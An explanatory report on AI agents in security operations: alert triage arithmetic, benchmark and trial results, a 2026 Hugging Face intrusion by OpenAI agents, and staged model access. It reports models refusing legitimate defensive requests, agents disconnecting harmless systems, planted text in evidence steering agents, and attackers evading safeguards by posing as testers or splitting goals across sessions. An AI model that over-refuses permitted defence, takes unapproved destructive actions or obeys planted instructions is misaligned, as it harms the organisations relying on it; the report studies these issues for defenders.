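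Proving by hand that a program has a given property can take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A model that writes proofs could save much of this time. Attempting a proof can also reveal bugs, because nobody can prove a property the program lacks.

People still have to choose what to prove. The proof about the photo viewer would hold even for a version that deleted every title, so somebody has to state separately that titles must appear correctly. A proof also holds only under its stated conditions, so a title of 10,001 characters could still crash the viewer.

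## Detecting attacks and responding to them

A patch does not help against a stolen password or a flaw that nobody has found yet, so defenders also have to detect attacks under way and stop them. In a large organisation this is the job of a security operations centre, whose staff spend much of their time ruling out false alarms.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an account in the ferry company's ticket office starts copying thousands of customer records at 2:40 one morning. The resulting alert goes through six stages.

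| Stage | What happens | What the agent does | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | Software records logins and network connections, and a rule raises the alert | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| **Triage** | The centre decides whether the alert deserves attention | Compares it with the account's usual behaviour and may close an obvious false alarm alone | The rules on what it may close |
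| **Investigation** | The centre traces the login and the account's other activity | Searches the logs alone and finds a second login, to the backup server | Nothing, if the agent only reads |
| **Decision** | The centre settles what happened and how to respond | Proposes an explanation and a response | The response |
| **Containment** | The company locks the account and disconnects the backup server | Proposes both steps, or locks the account alone if the company allowed this in advance | Disconnecting a server |
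| **Recovery** | Staff rebuild the server, change passwords and close the way in | Drafts the list of repairs | Changes to live systems |

Companies differ in how much they let AI do on its own. Microsoft sells an agent that closes reports of suspicious emails by itself if it classifies the emails as harmless. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system that is not fully autonomous, in which several models query the logs and put an alert in context.

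### The base-rate problem

Most recorded events are harmless, so even a good detector produces mainly false alarms. Suppose the ferry company records 10,000 events in a day and 10 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). Only 8% of the alerts are real. Checking all 109 at ten minutes each would take 18 hours.

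An AI triage stage could filter these alerts before a person sees them. The table is based on the assumption that this second stage recognises 90% of the real attacks it receives.

| False alerts it lets through | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| **8%** | 8.1 | 8 | 50% |
| **1%** | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |

For half of the remaining alerts to be real, the second-stage filter has to reject about 92% of the false ones. It also rejects some real attacks, and it cannot recover the one that the detector missed. The loss can still be worthwhile. If staff have time to check only 20 alerts a day and pick them at random from the original 109, they will find fewer than two attacks on average. With the middle version of the filter, they can check all 16 remaining alerts and find about eight.

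*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five models from 2025 investigate attacks. In one part of the test, based on logs from a DARPA dataset, every model recognised all five attacks. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 harmless log excerpts (8.3%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 (80%). The models tended to treat unusual file names and any high-volume activity as suspicious.

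GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 145 excerpts, or 8.3%. That rate would be almost exactly good enough if it applied to alerts, but a single flagged excerpt is enough to make a whole situation look like an attack. The excerpts came from only ten harmless situations. If the 12 mistakes were spread at random, they would have affected about six of the ten situations. A filter that let through 60% of false alarms would save much less work than one that let through 8.3%. With so few situations, the true rate is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

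### Wrong containment

A false alert wastes a few minutes when it reaches a person, but it can do much more harm when an agent has the power to act on it. Suppose the 2:40 alert came from a new backup program that copies customer records every night, and the agent responded by disconnecting the booking server. Nobody would be able to buy a ticket in the morning, even though there had been no attack.

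Waiting for approval also gives a real intruder more time. If containment costs C, an attack left alone costs L, and the alert has probability p of being real, containment is worthwhile when pL > C, or p > C/L. Suppose the attack would cost £500,000. Disconnecting the booking server costs £100,000 in lost sales, so the company should be at least 20% sure the alert is real. Locking one clerk's account costs perhaps £500, so the company need only be 0.1% sure. An unfiltered alert, with its 8% chance of being real, justifies locking the account but not disconnecting the server. This is a good reason to let agents take small, reversible steps alone and to require approval for larger ones.

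Models tested in early 2026 did not show this restraint. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four of them in charge of 40 simulated incidents each. Each model could search logs and emails, disconnect machines, block internet addresses and reset accounts while a simulated attacker kept advancing. Each incident lasted up to 15 steps.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Average step of first action |
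|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| **DeepSeek 3.2** | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| **Gemini 3** | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless systems too. Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and made fewer mistakes. Much of the difference in mistakes comes from Sonnet 4.5 acting in fewer incidents. In the incidents where it did act, it took at least one wrong action 72% of the time, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. All four models' instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged them to use the tools.

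An attacker can also try to provoke these mistakes. Investigators have to read emails and files that the attacker wrote, and these can contain text meant to mislead an AI agent, such as a false claim that the booking server is infected. Barnes planted such text in the evidence. Crude commands rarely worked, but text that fitted the situation influenced the agents' actions in 15% to 25% of cases.

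### Trials of Security Copilot

The best evidence on how AI affects analysts' work comes from Microsoft's randomised trials of its own product, Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues describe the first trials, which they summarised in March 2024. Participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote a report and chose how to respond, with or without the copilot.

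Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* covers a trial of Security Copilot with 147 security professionals. Experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with the copilot, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. Beginners were 26% faster and 44% more accurate, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. The 73% in that headline refers only to accuracy in choosing the right repairs.

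A person still did every task in these trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the Microsoft agent that closes harmless reports by itself. Employees had already done the first round of filtering by reporting only suspicious emails, so about 12% of the reports in Microsoft's random sample were malicious, a far easier starting point than 10 events in 10,000.

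Bono, who works at Microsoft, had 167 outside analysts each judge 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdicts and explanations. A third got the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them. Bono then calculated what would happen if analysts read only the emails the agent considered malicious, as they do when using the product.

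With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the study's 93 emails. In Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples, the agent caught closer to 80% of malicious emails, and a similar share of its "malicious" verdicts were right. With that accuracy, the gain is about fivefold. It falls to 3.1-fold if 20% of the reports are malicious. Either way, most of the gain comes from analysts not having to read the emails that the agent closes.

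If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, it closes the other 20% without anyone looking at them, which is about 24 malicious emails per 1,000 reported. In Bono's calculation, the agent and analysts together then caught 70% of malicious emails, while analysts working alone caught 79%. This difference was not statistically significant, and analysts working alone would need far more time.

Bono concludes that there is little benefit in having analysts recheck the closed emails. When the agent wrongly classified an email as harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. A company could instead have someone check a sample of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

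There is much less data from the field. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. This vendor figure measures time saved on triage, so it does not show how many attacks the agent missed and is not evidence about agents that disconnect machines. Microsoft also cites "independent" trials in which verdicts were 77% more accurate, but the same figure appears in Bono's paper, and Bono works for Microsoft.

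### Benchmarks of investigation

Investigation takes longer than triage and requires an agent to connect evidence from different places. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this with eight attacks on a fictional company, simulated in Microsoft's cloud. The agent starts from one alert and has to answer a question about another part of the attack, such as which account the intruder used next. It searches 57 tables of logs and has to work out their structure for itself.

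A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that contains some of the intermediate findings earns part of a point. On the 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582, compared with 0.293 for GPT-4o. These averages include partial credit, so they are not the share of questions each model answered correctly.

The agents relied heavily on alerts from existing security software. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when the researchers removed the alerts, and rose to 0.459 when they kept only the alerts. Keeping only the alerts made the task easier partly because the questions came from them. A new kind of attack might not trigger any alerts, leaving an agent with only the raw logs.

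*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find attacks in logs without questions or hints. Each agent received between 75,000 and 135,000 log records and had to mark the exact time of every malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8% of these events on average. The paper's minimum standard for unsupervised use was finding at least half of the events for every type of attacker activity. No model met it, although Opus 4.6 reached the 50% threshold for 5 of the 13 types.

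The 3.8% figure may understate how useful the agents are in practice, because one attack can produce many malicious events, and an agent that marks only a few of them might still alert a person to the attack. But it would not have traced everything the intruder did, which staff need to know before they can be sure they have removed the intruder.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models on two more specialised tasks. In the first, models answered multiple-choice questions about records of malicious programs run in an isolated environment, and got between 23% and 34% right. In the second, they answered questions about published reports on attackers, and scored 43% to 53% when they saw the pages as images and 5 to 10 points more when they received the text. The marking is strict, because a question can have several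 right options and a model must select all of them and no others.

These scores date from November 2025, and *CyberThreat-Eval* points out that human analysts rarely receive their work as multiple-choice questions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey from May 2026, found that none of the standard benchmarks it reviewed directly measured triage accuracy on real alerts. The investigation scores above include no models from the second half of 2026, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

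### Detection and forensics at Hugging Face

Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security records when an intrusion occurred in July 2026. This system raised the alarm by connecting several signals.

Hugging Face apparently took at least three days to detect the intrusion. The attack began on 9 July, and the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had obtained administrator rights within 13 hours, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, explains for the SANS Institute that the early probes were individually too minor to be escalated. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

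Hugging Face then had to find out what the attackers had done. A person reading one event a minute would need more than 280 hours to read the 17,000 recorded events, so the company had AI agents analyse the full record instead. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from false trails. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

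The record was also unusually confusing because it contained the attacking agents' own commentary, along with code from their hacking test that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee reports that staff could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding was expensive, but it did not require staff to reconstruct every detail of the attack correctly.

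Hugging Face credits AI with detecting and analysing the attack, but does not say that AI contained it. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help cancelling some of the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### Refusals that block defenders

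Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the record within the company.

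The providers had good reason to be cautious. Someone who submits thousands of attack commands and asks what they achieved may be a victim, or an attacker who wants to know which ones to improve. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign got help from Claude partly by posing as security testers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals in the attacking models, so the intrusion does not show that refusals fail to stop attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards.

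But refusals can delay defenders when they have the least time. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defended live systems against professional attackers. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 18.9% for incident response, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for strengthening systems against attack, but zero for reading logs. The models are from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

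Models refused students who said they were defenders or had permission more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). These students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also retested the same requests with these statements removed, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often make such claims. Refusals could hinder an autonomous defender more than they did the students, because its standing instructions are likely to include such a statement and nobody may be there to rephrase a blocked request.

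A claim typed into a conversation is poor evidence of who someone is, so it makes more sense for providers to check defenders' identities separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that relax some safeguards for approved security users, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. A company has to join before it needs the help, and approval may not cover the strongest models. Both SANS commentaries therefore recommend having an open-weight model ready as well. The Storm Center advises testing any incident-response model on real malicious files beforehand.

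## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An agent that finds a flaw can help an attacker exploit it or the maintainers repair it. The result depends on whether the exploit or the installed fix comes first, so faster work on both sides does not cancel out.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when attackers have a working exploit to when an organisation installs the fix. It is zero if the fix comes first.

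Suppose the maker of the ferry company's database publishes a fix on day 0.

| Exploit ready | Fix installed | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 14** | Day 30 | 16 days |
| **Day 1** | Day 30 | 29 days |
| **Day 1** | Day 3 | 2 days |
| **Day −7** | Day 3 | 10 days |

In the second row, an AI agent has cut the time needed to write the exploit from two weeks to one day, which leaves the company exposed for 13 more days. The company can more than offset this by installing the fix on day 3 instead of day 30. In the last row, attackers had the exploit a week before the fix came out. Even a company that installed the fix immediately would have been exposed for seven days, so it needs some other protection against zero-days.

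The window measures opportunity and not harm. Attackers may never try the ferry company, or a second barrier may stop them.

### Exploit and patch times

Published figures on how soon attackers exploit a flaw differ greatly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses data from the security company Rapid7 on 43 serious flaws that attackers started exploiting between July and September 2026. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attacks recorded on servers running the company's software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analyses the US government's catalogue of flaws with confirmed attacks.

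| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Pogorelec** | Disclosure to exploitation, 43 flaws | Average of 3 days; 71% within a week |
| **CrowdSec** | Publication to first recorded attack, 332 flaws | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| **Kutscher** | Patch to exploitation, 2025 | Estimated average of −7 days |
| **Heaton** | Publication to confirmed exploitation, 1,656 flaws | Median of 272 days; 23% within a week |

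Much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different flaws. Even a few old flaws would push an average well above three days, so Rapid7's sample probably consists of recently disclosed ones. The government catalogue contains many old flaws, and it opened only in late 2021. A flaw published in 2015 therefore has a gap of at least six years between publication and listing, even if attackers used it in the first week. The 272-day figure overstates how long attackers wait, although old flaws do remain useful to them.

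Mandiant's average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few very early exploits can make the average negative even if most come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is −7. Most of the fall took place before agents could write difficult exploits, so AI cannot be the main cause.

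Few flaws are ever exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Those 146 were about 0.8% of disclosures. A company that knew which flaws attackers would choose could put off fixing most of the others.

Organisations patch flaws far more slowly than attackers exploit them. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch others. If attackers have an exploit on day 3 and an organisation installs the fix on day 87, it is exposed for 84 days. The credit rating agency Moody's based these figures on February 2026 data about flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so organisations may have become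 faster since.

### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one route in, so defenders have to close them all. Suppose the ferry company has 200 internet-facing systems and a 99% chance of patching each one on time. If each system's chance is independent of the others, the chance that it patches all 200 on time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An agent that can check every system with little effort is more likely than a human attacker to find an unpatched one. The attacker has less of an advantage once inside the network, where a single conspicuous step can alert the defenders.

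Attackers can also fail without losing much. Most of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, and the agents tried something else. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a post in which Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a related argument. An exploit either works or does not, and agents do well when they get such a clear signal. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and a wrong action can break the system they are trying to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

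Chismon thinks organisations should start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC's framework for judging riskier uses covers how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the action is.

Old systems are the attackers' third advantage. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, argues that AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne blames organisations for doing "tech on the cheap", for instance by keeping systems that their makers no longer support. Even state-backed attackers often use flaws that already have patches.

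Earlier academic analyses reached a similar conclusion from these asymmetries, citing hospitals as an example of slow patching. But their argument is mostly about how defenders work today. Some of the patching delay comes from testing, which agents could speed up, and some comes from limited budgets and from equipment that nobody can replace quickly.

### The case for defenders

Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it. If an agent finds a flaw at that stage, developers can fix it before release, so attackers never get a vulnerable version to exploit and customers don't have to install a patch. Each repair also removes a flaw for good, so attackers have to keep finding new ones.

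Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and the maker's agent finds and removes 80. An attacker with the same agent would mostly have found those same 80, so they would find few of the remaining 20. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker has a better model, or if programmers add new flaws as fast as the agent removes old ones.

Defenders have the strongest advantage in software whose source code is secret. With open-source software, attackers can read the code too, and every published fix gives them a clue to the flaw in older versions. Fixing a flaw also doesn't protect customers who never update.

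According to Martin, the NCSC's annual report of November 2026 predicts that in the long run the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The NCSC adds that this advantage depends on investment and disciplined adoption. The prediction is compatible with Chismon's warning two months earlier, which was about agents that respond to attacks on live systems. Searching code for flaws is much safer, because a false alarm wastes time but does not stop a service.

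Some early results support British officials' optimism. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC describes government teams finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover. Project DROMOS, a four-week trial that the government extended to its live systems, found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The government has not said how many turned out to be real or how many its staff have fixed.

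AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, also predicts gains from strengthening systems and detecting threats. The government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned network of defensive agents, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon's objection applies directly to blocking.

So far, the increase in discovered flaws is much easier to see than any increase in attacks. Microsoft broke its record for monthly security updates three times in a row in 2026, and the Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing an operational part, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases. Kutscher writes that most successful break-ins in 2025 came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

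These figures count reports, and investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI. Attackers may also need time to adopt new tools. The lack of a visible surge is good evidence against the claim that AI has already overwhelmed defenders, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in 2027.

### Agents on both sides

In 2025 Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 attack/defence capture-the-flag matches on Hack The Box's platform, each between two AI teams. Each team received an identical vulnerable Linux machine and ran two agents at once, one to break into the opponent's machine and one to protect its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had a better model.

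The defending agent had full administrator access to its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only the opponent's address. Matches lasted 15 minutes. Teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping their services available. The 23 matches produced 46 team results.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Broke into the opponent's machine** | 13 | 28.3% |
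| **Patched at least one vulnerability** | 25 | 54.3% |
| **Patched and kept services fully available** | 11 | 23.9% |
| **Patched, kept services available and stopped all break-ins** | 7 | 15.2% |

By the simplest measure, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, a statistically significant difference. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available. Defending agents often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote logins. When success required full availability, the defenders' rate fell slightly below the attackers'. It fell further when they also had to prevent every break-in, but neither gap between defenders and attackers was statistically significant.

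The strictest measure is harsh on defenders because it counts a team that patched nothing as a failure, even if its opponent never got in. Attackers failed to break in 33 times out of 46, so most machines stayed safe, whatever the reason. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws. Captured flags decided only three of the rest, and the other eight went to the team that had kept its own services running better.

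The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two sides were equal. With full availability required, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The true uncertainty may be larger because both teams in a match had the same machine, so their results were not independent.

People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, and an early version of the harness had trouble connecting to machines it had broken into. Fifteen minutes may have been too short for attacks with several steps, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than the models of late 2026. The experiment's most useful finding is probably how often a defender's repair damaged something else, which is the problem that worries Chismon.

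### Staged access

AI companies can try to give defenders a lead by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that the company restricted the model so that governments, technology companies and banks could secure their systems before a wider release. The programme, Project Glasswing, soon produced thousands of serious findings.

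Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks who users are and relaxes some safeguards for approved defenders. It initially limited advanced security work with GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users get the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the aim is for defenders to find and address flaws before attackers do.

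Defenders' head start has to cover installing fixes as well as finding flaws. Suppose defenders get a model 120 days before attackers have an equally good one. They find a flaw on day 20, and the maintainers publish a fix on day 34. If organisations take the median 87 days to install it, half of them are still vulnerable on day 121, after attackers have caught up. If they take three days, the fix is in place by day 37, 83 days before attackers catch up.

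Releasing the fix can also create a risk during the lead. Before its release on day 34, perhaps nobody outside the programme knew about the flaw. Afterwards, an attacker with an older model can study the fix and write an exploit for machines that still lack it. Staged access therefore works best for software that updates itself, such as browsers, and worst for equipment that people have to update by hand.

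A lead also lasts only while safeguards keep attackers from using the model's full abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful security requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other layers of protection, including filters and account monitoring. But an attacker can keep trying and reuse whatever works, so the average over a fixed set of requests may understate the risk from a determined attacker. Pogorelec reports that some real attackers got past safeguards by spreading a malicious goal over several AI sessions.

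Stricter safeguards also hinder defenders, as they did when providers blocked Hugging Face's forensic work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Approving more defenders would reduce this friction, but attackers could steal the additional accounts or obtain them under false pretences.

### The open-weight lag

Restrictions on access do not apply to open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot cut off their access, and they can alter the model to remove its refusals. Poireault reports that AISI estimates open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. Going by the midpoints, the lead that access restrictions give defenders has shrunk by almost a third, from 8 months to 5.5.

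OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag behind it by as much as they lagged behind past models, one could match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection, because the lag might not hold for such a large advance. Moody's also expects high computing costs to limit large-scale attacks temporarily.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that capabilities like those of Mythos will probably spread, so containing one model would not be enough. It cites the progress that 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese security company, has reported with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. It also suggests that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to whichever side has more of what people can still add, such as niche skills or help from an insider.

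Open-weight models help defenders too, especially those whose requests commercial providers refuse. But defenders still have to install fixes, whereas an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available.

### The NCSC's December 2026 advice

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

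Its advice has three parts:

- **Reduce exposure to the internet.** Organisations should disconnect whatever does not need to be online and put many other systems behind a login service or a private network. They should monitor what remains and patch it "within hours (rather than days)".
- **Retire old systems.** If an organisation cannot scan, patch or monitor a system that faces the internet, it should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume that somebody may already have broken in.
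- **Strengthen everything else.** This includes using passkeys (which replace passwords), testing backups and practising the response to an attack.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this is new and warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks the latest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards. It also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, which helps only if somebody responds in time.

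Disconnecting systems from the internet belongs at the top of the list because it also protects against unreported flaws. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's data, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user. If a system cannot be reached from the internet, an attacker there cannot exploit such a flaw directly, even if no patch exists.

Patching within hours is harder advice to follow. It would close most of the 84-day window in the earlier example, but it leaves little time for testing, and a faulty patch could take the ferry company's bookings offline. The company could reduce this risk by trying the patch on one server first and keeping a quick way to undo it. If the booking system is too fragile even for that, the company can put it behind a better-maintained server so customers never connect to it directly.
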